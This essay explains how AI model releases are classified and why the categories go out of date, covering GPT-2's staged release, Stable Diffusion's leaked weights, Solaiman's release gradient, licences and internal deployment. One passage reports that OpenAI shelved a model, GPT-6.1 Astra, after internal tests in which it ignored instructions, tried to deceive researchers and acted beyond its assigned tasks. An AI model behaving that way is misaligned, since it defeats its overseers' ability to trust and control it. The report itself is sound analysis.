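# How AI Model Releases Are Classified, and Why the Categories Go Out of Date

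## What is released, to whom, and how releases are classified

A developer releases an AI model when it makes the model, or part of it, available for people outside the organisation to use or inspect. It may offer the public a chat application, sell access to programmers, give the model to a few approved laboratories, or post the model's files online for anyone to copy. Often it does several of these, at once or in sequence. Developers, researchers and governments classify these arrangements with terms such as "closed", "staged", "gated", "open-weight" and "open source", and some legal duties now depend on the classification. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its obligations. The terms have no settled definitions. A survey by Paris and colleagues, summarised in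 *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), found 98 distinct concepts of openness across different fields.

Much of the early discussion used only two categories, "released" and "not released". In *Beyond “Release” vs. “Not Release”* (2021), Sastry objected that this left most of the options unexplored. The essay was a reply to a Stanford report that had listed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as "not released at all", although a limited pool of people already had access to it over the internet.

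### What a model consists of

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, determine those probabilities. To run the model, a user needs the weights, the architecture (the plan of the computation), the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), and inference code (which carries out the computation). Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call a model open-weight only if the developer supplies all four.

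Developers use data and code to produce a model's weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides a model into datasets, code and weights. It treats documentation, safeguards and licences as attributes of those components, which allows for cases where a developer puts a generous licence on the weights but keeps the data secret. It also separates the model from the system around it. A chatbot, for example, is a system that includes a model, an interface, hidden instructions and usually some filters.

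An outsider's options depend on which of these components the developer releases. An application programming interface (API) lets other programs send requests to the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.

| What the outsider gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through a finished application | Asking questions and reading the answers |
| API access | Building the model into other software, testing it in bulk |
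| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapting the model, within limits the provider sets |
| Weights and inference code | Running the model privately, fine-tuning it freely, inspecting its internal computations, stripping out its safeguards |
| Checkpoints (weights saved partway through training) | Studying how the model changed as it learned |
| Training code | Seeing how the developer trained the model, retraining it on other data |
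| Training data | Looking for bias, or for test questions that leaked into training |
| Weights, all code and all training data | Rebuilding the model, given enough computing power |

Few releases reach the last row, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody outside the developer can reproduce a model from scratch without that code and data. Outsiders can still modify such a model, but they cannot trace how it was made.

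This is one reason the vocabulary of open-source software fits AI models badly. A programmer who has the source code of an ordinary program can read it, change a line and rebuild the program. Basdevant and colleagues ask what the equivalent would be for a model. The weights are the part people modify, but there seems to be no simple way to find and remove the contribution of one fraudulent document short of retraining. The training data is readable, but editing it doesn't change the model until someone pays for a new training run.

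### Holding the weights and querying a server

With hosted or API access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The user sends and receives text, and the provider can log the exchange, filter it, alter the model or refuse service. Someone who downloads the weights has their own copy and can use it without the developer's involvement.

Hosted models are harder to study than models with downloadable weights. Michaelov and colleagues cite a benchmark on recognising prime numbers, where GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the measurements on them. A hosted product may also contain hidden instructions, filters, web search or a second model, and an outside researcher cannot tell which part produced a given answer. A fully closed product does not expose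 the probabilities behind its output, which most methods for estimating a model's confidence need. Downloaded weights largely remove these obstacles, though some research on a model's internal workings still requires the training data or code.

For most other people, a model on the developer's server is easier to use than one they have to run themselves. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility, since not everyone who can download a model can use it. It describes the hardware needed in early 2025 to run two of the best models with downloadable weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, even with its weights stored at reduced precision. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed eight of the larger H200s, which cost $256,000 in total, excluding servers. Anthropic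 charged $3 per million input tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid for the hardware itself. Renting processors lowers the barrier to running a downloaded model, and small models can run on a personal computer.

A provider can withdraw access to a model only if it hosts the model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter as 5:21 p.m. and says the company must disable both models for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did so late that day. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

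Microsoft has had less success withdrawing models that people could download. In April 2024 its researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it within hours because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and reposted it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft also released a speech generator, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025 and removed its speech-generation code on 5 September, after finding people using the tool in ways it had not intended, according to the company's *VibeVoice* (2025) page. A user had uploaded a copy of the largest version's weights on 4 September, and the mirror page *vibevoice-models* still links to it. The copy is under the original MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files.

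The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes removing weights from the main hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to a determined person. A developer of downloadable weights can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it, whereas a provider can fix a hosted model for all its users at once. A hosting provider keeps this control only while the weights stay secret. According to the report, there was no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

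### What a licence adds

Anyone who has a model's weights can run, copy and modify them, but the licence states which of these the developer permits and on what conditions. Under the definition that the G7 digital ministers (2026) adopted, an open-source licence permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions. Other licences prohibit commercial use, use in certain countries, or certain applications.

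It is uncertain how far the terms of a model release bind users. Software licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, think it unlikely that model weights qualify for copyright, although courts have not settled the point. Some developers add an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. To be binding, the policy needs the user's consent or something courts accept as a substitute, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms placed behind a link without clear notice. The policy may also conflict with the licence. Chae and colleagues think that Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, grants rights too broad and unconditional to allow a separate ban on particular uses.

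The researchers checked how often these problems arise by examining the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as of January 2026. Of these, 85% had an explicit licence, and 61.4% had a permissive open-source one. The researchers found an acceptable use policy for only 21.2%. That count leaves out the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, which make up nearly a fifth of the sample. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, and Alibaba publishes a usage policy elsewhere that the models' documentation doesn't mention. Someone who downloads a Qwen model could reasonably believe that no such policy exists.

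*Beyond the Binary* concludes that what people can technically obtain matters more than what a licence allows, based on the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. That seems right about users who mean to break the rules, but it is less convincing about a company that sells a product built on the weights. A lawsuit over the licence could harm such a company, and its lawyers may reject a model because of a single clause.

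Sources also disagree about whether "open-weight" depends on the licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to any model whose weights the public can download, including Meta's Llama models, which have restrictive terms. The G7 reserves "open weights" for models under an open-source licence and uses "weights available" for downloadable models under other licences. "Downloadable weights" is a neutral term that applies whatever the licence.

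### Three kinds of scheme

In February 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout*, summarised this meeting, the Columbia Convening, and sorted the existing schemes into three kinds:

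- A binary definition sets conditions, and a model either meets them or fails. The Open Source Initiative, a body that approves software licences, was then drafting its Open Source AI Definition on this pattern.
- A gradient arranges releases from less open to more open. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed six levels between "fully closed" and "fully open".
- Criteria scoring gives marks for separate attributes and reports a result such as 7 out of 9. Liesenfeld and colleagues compared chat models in this way in their project *Opening up ChatGPT*.

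Each kind of classification loses some information. A binary definition puts a developer that releases almost everything required in the same category as one that releases nothing. A gradient assumes that developers release components in a fixed order, but a developer could publish its training data and withhold the weights. Two models can get the same total score without having any released component in common. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless chose a binary definition, based on whether a model's weights are widely available, and called it reductive but useful. Their reason was that many of the risks people attribute to open models arise at a single step, when the developer gives up exclusive control of the weights.

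In practice, a single scheme can mix different kinds of classification. The G7 ministers say that openness is "not binary" and then define four tiers, each with its own entry conditions. Different schemes can also label the same model differently. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies them as open-weight, while *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses them as its example of "partially open" models, a category it distinguishes from "open weights".

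People use these schemes for different purposes. A developer planning a release needs to know which components to publish for a given purpose, and participants at the Columbia Convening asked for a guide to this. Researchers use the schemes to compare models. *MusGO* (2025), for instance, ranks 16 music generators on a 100-point scale, and only one of them has fully open training data. Legislators writing an exemption need a yes-or-no test for whether a company owes the duty. Problems are likely when a scheme built for one purpose is used for another, such as when a research category becomes a legal threshold.

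### Four questions to put to a scheme

Kapoor and colleagues describe a release by which assets the developer provides, who may have them, what they may be used for, and how all of this changes over time. A single label or score cannot capture all of that. Four questions help identify what a given scheme leaves out.

1. Does a category lump together unlike releases? "Not released" once covered GPT-3, which outsiders were using every day, along with models that nobody outside the developer could touch.
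2. Can one model sit in two categories at once? In early 2025 anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, or leave it on someone else's server and pay $5 per million tokens of input.
3. Does a model move between categories over time? Fable 5 was on sale, then unavailable to every customer, then due back on sale, all within three weeks.
4. Does the difference that matters depend on something the scheme does not record? If it records only weights and licences, a model that runs on a personal computer can share a category with one that needs a quarter of a million dollars' worth of processors.

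## GPT-2 and staged release

In 2019 OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months and came to call this a "staged release". The term now covers any gradual release of a model or its parts. The term describes a sequence of events, so it doesn't fit well with categories such as "hosted" or "downloadable", which describe what outsiders can get on a given day.

### Four sizes in nine months

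OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more. The full model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI withheld those weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It instead published a much smaller version, a technical paper and the code for generating text.

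OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not promise to release anything more. It did not adopt the term "staged release" until a May update, where it defined the term as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The pauses between releases would let people assess each model and the effects of releasing it before the next one appeared. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), a reporter for MIT Technology Review described this as a revised stance. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan".

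| 2019 | Largest GPT-2 anyone could download | What else OpenAI published at that step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, a template contract for sharing models |
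| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but the models are the same. OpenAI released the smaller models first because it was worried about misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, explains that larger models tend to write more coherently, so OpenAI could use what it learned from a small one to decide about the next. OpenAI released the last and largest model on 5 November, and The Next Web noted in its headline that this was the model once "too dangerous to release".

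### What OpenAI learned between the steps

While the public had the smaller models, four universities and institutes studied the larger ones. Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on measuring bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output. Some partners received the model itself, and others received access through a secure interface. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the contract barred partners from using the model commercially or passing it on. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

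The Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The comparison is sensible, but each release becomes the baseline for the next, so a developer that takes small enough steps could justify each one this way, however large the total change.

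Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and the resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, which it judged too low for use on its own. In its August update, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why, suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 written by people.

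OpenAI found very little actual misuse. Its staff monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They found no sign that anyone was building the tools. This is decent evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

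### The dispute over withholding the model

Many researchers objected immediately. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, they accused OpenAI of a media stunt that stirred up fear and held back an important advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement while academics had no access. It also complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, so outsiders could not check how dangerous the model was.

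OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. EFF thought the comparison useless, because no vendor can patch a society's vulnerability to fake news and OpenAI had set no date for full publication. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, drew the same comparison in OpenAI's favour. If a powerful text generator appears without warning, nobody can prepare, much as when attackers learn of a flaw before its vendor does. The May plan partly answered EFF's complaint about the missing date. I think the complaint about the missing vendor still applies to any staged release, because the delay helps only if somebody uses it to build a defence.

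Other critics doubted that withholding the weights would stop anyone dangerous. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding them hurt students and academics with few resources and did little to prevent malicious groups from building their own copy. Howard estimated that a copy would cost at most about $100,000. That price would shut out small organisations for a while, but not a foreign government trying to swing an election, which he considered the most likely serious abuser.

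Two attempts at replication tested this. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. *Addendum*, his account of the result, reported that the model was far weaker than GPT-2. On one standard test of predicting text, where lower is better, it scored 109.47 against GPT-2's 8.63. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest model, and he decided not to release it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, did much better. *OpenGPT-2*, which they published with colleagues in August 2019, reported results similar to GPT-2's on most datasets and put the computing cost at about $50,000. They also posted the weights for anyone to download, and after that OpenAI's delay did little to keep people from getting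 a model of this kind.

The cost barrier has since almost disappeared. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calculated that OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run cost about $43,000. Karpathy says he can now spend three hours and about $73 training a model that gets a better average score on 22 tests.

OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could reproduce its work, but it wanted to limit how many did so early on and to gain time for discussion. In August, shortly before the Brown release, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a model of the full size. It took this as evidence that laboratories could coordinate. By November others had released larger models, and OpenAI completed the staged release mainly to give the field a full example to learn from. Jack Clark, its policy director,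 had already made that case to MIT Technology Review, arguing that a field that expects to handle high-stakes research needs precedents and that somebody has to create them.

GPT-2's staged release had some influence as a precedent. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of their own text generator, Grover. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, since testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. GPT-2's release holds up less well as a forecast of harm. Clark wrote five years later that people who predict AI risks have a poor record on the timing, scale and severity of harms (quoted in Willison (2024), *GPT-2 five years later*).

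### Stable Diffusion's broken sequence

Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, followed a different plan in 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described a "first stage" in which anyone could have the code but only approved researchers could download the weights, with a public release to follow. Meanwhile, other people could try the model on the company's servers. According to 80 Level, a digital-art publication, the developers restricted the weights to prevent misuse.

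Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after that hosted access began. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the episode to 17 August and records that 4chan users reportedly obtained the model and used it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. Stability AI released the weights publicly on 22 August, according to Willison (2022), *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. By those dates, the leak brought general access forward by only five days. The model needed just one graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory, so many people could use a leaked copy immediately.

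A competitor could defeat the delay in releasing GPT-2's larger models by training one of its own, which takes money and skill. Stable Diffusion's stages limited who could hold the weights, and one recipient could defeat that limit just by sharing the file. Solaiman therefore considers approval lists unreliable for downloadable models, although they still present some obstacle. OpenAI had already noted in its 2019 report that each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

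### Three things a developer can stage

These cases differ because a developer can stage a release along at least three lines:

- **Model size.** The developer releases a small model first and larger ones later.
- **Recipients.** The model stays the same, but more people may use or download it at each step.
- **Components.** The developer publishes some parts first, such as code, and others later, such as weights or data.

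The table compares the models OpenAI offered to the general public with the steps Stability AI planned.

| | GPT-2, public releases | Stable Diffusion, planned steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Larger at each step | The same throughout |
| Who could download the weights | Everyone, at every step | Approved researchers, then everyone |
| What the public could download | Weights and code from the start | Code first, weights later |

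Each sequence mostly held fixed what the other changed. But OpenAI's partners had the full GPT-2 model months before the public did, and OpenAI also released sample outputs and some training data along the way. GPT-2's release therefore combined all three kinds of staging, which the term "staged" does not distinguish.

Size is also an imperfect measure of how much a developer has held back. Leahy's model had as many parameters as the full GPT-2 but wrote far worse. Someone comparing two staged releases would need to know what each model could do at each step as well as how large it was.

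The label can also go out of date. Solaiman's 2023 gradient lists GPT-2 as a staged release because it sorts models by their original method of release, but Solaiman notes that GPT-2 might count as downloadable today. Both descriptions are correct, but someone deciding whether a safeguard can still be enforced needs the current status, while a historian of OpenAI's policy needs the sequence of releases. In June 2019, GPT-2 didn't even have a single current status, because anyone could download the 355-million-parameter model but only OpenAI and its partners could use the largest one.

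An observer can't always recognise a staged release while it is happening. In February 2019, OpenAI had made a small GPT-2 model public and kept a large one private, with no commitment to release it. Even in August, OpenAI warned that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to publish the last version. If it had stopped there, the same first three steps would have left three smaller models available to download and the largest permanently closed.

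## The six-level gradient of 2023 and its revisions

By 2023, companies were selling access to models through APIs, running them behind chat windows, posting their weights online or keeping them private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, placed these options on a scale from "fully closed" to "fully open". Solaiman had also been first author on OpenAI's earlier report on releasing GPT-2. Other researchers have since reprinted the 2023 scale, subdivided it and added to it.

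### Six levels and three groups of components

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Solaiman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps not even the news that the model exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The model in steps, over a predetermined period | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion as first planned |
| Hosted | Use of the model through an interface on someone else's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
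| Cloud-based or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Files they can run themselves, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, with at least basic documentation | GPT-J, GPT-Neo, BLOOM |

A fully closed model may be secret even from most of the developer's own staff. Alternatively, the developer may announce it and publish samples, but Solaiman warns that these can be a flattering selection, such as only animals and human silhouettes from an image generator. An API supports more research than a hosted application. For example, researchers used a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open research collective, to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

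Solaiman sorts the things a developer can release into three overlapping groups:

- **The model itself.** This covers the weights and the ability to query, adapt or examine the model.
- **Components for risk analysis.** These include the training data, evaluation results, and information about how the developer chose the data and who helped adapt the model.
- **Components for replication.** These include a technical paper, the training code, the settings for the training run and the measurements the developer took during it.

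Hosted and API access concern only the model itself, but the step from downloadable to fully open concerns the other components, so the gradient does not measure the same thing throughout.

The figure also shows a trade-off: towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study a model more easily, but the developer has less control over the risks. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), gives the example of Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter anyone running the model could remove by deleting one line of code. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can at least inspect the training examples customers send.

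The trade-off holds less well for auditing. How well auditors can examine a model depends on what they receive, which may be much more than the public gets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer can give auditors full access before release, so they could thoroughly audit a model that the public has never used. At the open end of the gradient, publishing a training set doesn't mean that anyone can check it. Solaiman points out that few tools existed for analysing datasets of that size.

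### Release trends from 2018 to 2022

Solaiman plotted well-known models from these five years by date and release method. Developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

The chart of all generative models, including those for image, audio and video, shows that the number of systems rose sharply after 2021, as did the number that were closed. Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems. OpenAI chose levels between closed and open more often than any other company. The most open releases came mainly from smaller organisations founded to work in the open, such as EleutherAI and BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers that built the language model BLOOM.

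These charts are decent evidence of what large companies announced, but they probably understate how much the companies kept closed, because undisclosed models can't be plotted. Solaiman also left out models that developers had fine-tuned or updated, including those trained on human feedback, the method companies use to make chatbots. And because no common measure of ability covers text, images and sound, the chart of all systems gives a minor model the same weight as a major one.

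### Gating, staging and dates

Solaiman writes that the gradient "does not fully capture the nuance" of a release. For example, a developer can offer hosted, API or downloadable access to everyone or only to approved people, so the paper puts all three under the heading "Gated to Public Access". OpenAI's early GPT-3 API admitted a limited pool of users, and Stability AI's plan for Stable Diffusion began with downloads for approved researchers. Both were gated, but they belong on different levels because one gave access through an API and the other through downloads.

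Restricting access works less well for downloadable models than for hosted ones, as Stable Diffusion's leak showed. *Beyond the Binary* nevertheless recommends gated downloads, open only to credentialed researchers, for future models that exceed a safety threshold but would clearly help science. This seems reasonable if a leak would be tolerable, but it is harder to defend if a developer is holding the model back because a leak could be disastrous.

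Staged release fits the gradient even less well because it is a sequence of releases. Solaiman places it next to "fully closed", although the public could download a small version of GPT-2 from the first day. GPT-2 also doesn't quite meet the definition of staged release, because OpenAI began without a predetermined period.

Solaiman places models on the gradient by their original release, so their positions don't reflect later changes. For example, OpenAI launched the image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted product and added API access seven months later. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

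One remedy is to treat staging, gating and the offer of a hosted version as separate attributes of a release rather than as alternatives, as Basdevant and colleagues do. A developer could give auditors access first, release the weights to everyone later, and run a paid service on the same model throughout. Their scheme can record all of that, but it can no longer place releases on a single gradient.

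### Unreleased models in daily use

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives safety as the reason. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

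Two months later, Anthropic published research on post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its researchers had used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical attack. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the work slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards, and that Anthropic sees no real-world risk to today's security.

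Under Solaiman's gradient, GPT-6.1 Astra and the unreleased Claude models are all "fully closed". OpenAI had cancelled Astra's launch, and the public could not use the Claude models either. But the public did receive the Claude models' findings, which cryptographers then had to assess. The gradient sorts models by outside access, so it does not record whether a model's findings were made public.

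The gradient also cannot show how much a company uses its own model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes models that a company uses internally before release from those it only ever uses internally. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before release. The paper's main concern is companies using their best models to design and train the next ones. A model used this way could shape every later product without anyone outside the company ever using it.

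Definitions of internal use also differ on whether outsiders may have access. The same paper quotes Meta, which counts only models restricted to its own personnel, and another definition that also allows "a few external experts". A model with five outside testers would count as internal under the looser definition but would not be fully closed in Solaiman's sense.

The missing distinction matters in law because many rules take effect only at release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use differs from public use because staff may run the model in a different configuration, with privileged access, and on high-stakes work. When a public product has a problem, customers and journalists notice and the company often fixes it, but nobody outside the company can notice a problem with an internal model.

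The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including in building other models. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that the code doesn't specify which details about internal use to disclose, and that developers have no standard way to report them. A classification could add a field for internal use, but filling it in would depend on what companies chose to reveal.

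### Subdividing the downloadable level

Seger and colleagues reprinted Solaiman's figure in 2023 and focused on its open end. People were using "open source" for both downloadable and fully open models, and the researchers found the downloadable level too broad for deciding what is safe to publish. They first split it into gated releases, which only specific people may download, and non-gated releases, which anyone may download. They count only non-gated releases as open source, whatever the licence, because a malicious user would not obey its terms.

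They then looked at what people can do with different combinations of files:

- With the architecture and weights, a competent programmer can run and fine-tune the model. Missing inference code is a small obstacle, since programmers can write their own or have a language model write it.
- With the code but no weights, an outsider has to train the model again. In 2023 only large technology companies, governments and well-funded start-ups could afford that for the best models.
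- With the training settings and the code for cleaning the data as well, reproducing the model becomes much easier.

Withholding weights also protects less over time. The researchers cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 a developer could in theory have trained an equally powerful model for $450,000. Releasing code without weights therefore gave others more in 2022 than it would have in 2020, although the release would have had the same label.

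Seger and colleagues offered a guide to the components as a starting point, not a finished set of sublevels. They called for a larger project, with open-source developers at its centre, to work out what each combination of components makes possible. That project is unlikely to produce a single gradient with more levels, because developers don't all release components in the same order.

### From availability to access

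In February 2025 Solaiman and six co-authors published a revision in which they left the levels unchanged and examined who can use what a developer has released. They group the factors that affect this under three headings. Resourcing covers the cost of hardware, hosting, running and adapting a model. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, the skill required, and restrictions by age or country. Utility covers what the model offers a particular user, such as the languages it handles and the length of text it accepts.

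They applied this to four leading language models, two with downloadable weights and two without. The figures are for early 2025, and prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Processors for running it yourself | 12 H100s, about $300,000 | 8 H200s, about $256,000 | Not possible | Not possible |
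| Who offers an API | Other companies | DeepSeek and others | OpenAI and others | Anthropic and others |
| API price, input | $5 | $0.27 | $10 | $3 |
| API price, output | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Languages listed | 8 | More than 70 | 27 | 13 |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
| Longest output, in tokens | 4,096 | 8,000 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

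Llama needs twelve processors to run at its original precision with the longest possible input, but only eight at reduced precision. DeepSeek's input price fell further, to $0.07, when its servers had recently processed the same text.

Knowing which models were downloadable would not have told a customer much about these differences. Llama and DeepSeek v3 share a level, but Llama's input price was more than 18 times as high. Someone without their own hardware would have paid less for Claude, which nobody could download, than for Llama, which anybody could. For a speaker of Zulu, the useful fact was that DeepSeek listed the language and the other three did not. (The language lists come from the developers' own documentation, so they show which languages a developer named and not how well the model handles them.)

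Access also affects risk. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025), a talk given that May, Solaiman said that one of the people behind the Cybertruck explosion of 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on the attack. Solaiman used the example to illustrate ease of use, since ChatGPT requires no technical skill. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, was too expensive for many researchers to run, and presumably for many criminals too. Solaiman also said that the 2023 figure did not account for how widely people would build small models with downloadable weights into other products.

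This revision explains far more than the original gradient about what a release means in practice, but it does not classify releases. A model's resourcing depends partly on the user, since a university with a computing cluster can run weights that a student with a laptop cannot. The numbers also go out of date quickly. Solaiman and colleagues call them broad approximations and warn that hardware and energy costs fluctuate heavily. Their three headings work best as a checklist to repeat for each model and group of users.

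### Seven rows in the International AI Safety Reports

Governments encountered a different version of the gradient in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts. It includes a table of release options from fully closed to fully open, and the 2026 edition updates the table. Both editions credit it to work by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, who is also one of Solaiman's co-authors on the 2025 paper.

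| Row | 2025 example | 2025 software analogy | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Flamingo | Hedge funds' trading algorithms | Flamingo again |
| Hosted access | Midjourney | Google Docs | Midjourney v7 |
| API access to the model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Squarespace | Claude 4 |
| API access to fine-tuning | GPT-4o | Salesforce's developer platform | GPT-5 |
| Weights available for download | Llama 3, Mixtral | Microsoft Word | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
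| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | BLOOM | Unreal Engine | BLOOM again |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | GPT-NeoX | Firefox, Linux | Row kept |

The table drops staged release from Solaiman's six levels, splits the API level in two and splits the fully open level by licence. The 2026 edition mentions staging elsewhere, as a way to reduce risk by releasing a model to progressively larger groups. Staging fits better there, because every remaining row in the table describes what people can do with a model at one moment.

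Splitting the fully open level changed BLOOM's classification. Solaiman had called BLOOM fully open in 2023, although the same paper mentions that the model's licence prohibits certain uses. The Safety Reports put it one row lower because of that licence, even though nothing about the model had changed.

The API rows are less successful. The 2025 table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its example of plain API access and GPT-4o as its example of fine-tuning, but Solaiman and colleagues recorded that customers could fine-tune Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. The same edition uses GPT-4o, as accessed through ChatGPT, to illustrate "partially open" models. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that people often call models in all of the first four rows "closed", including those that anyone can query.

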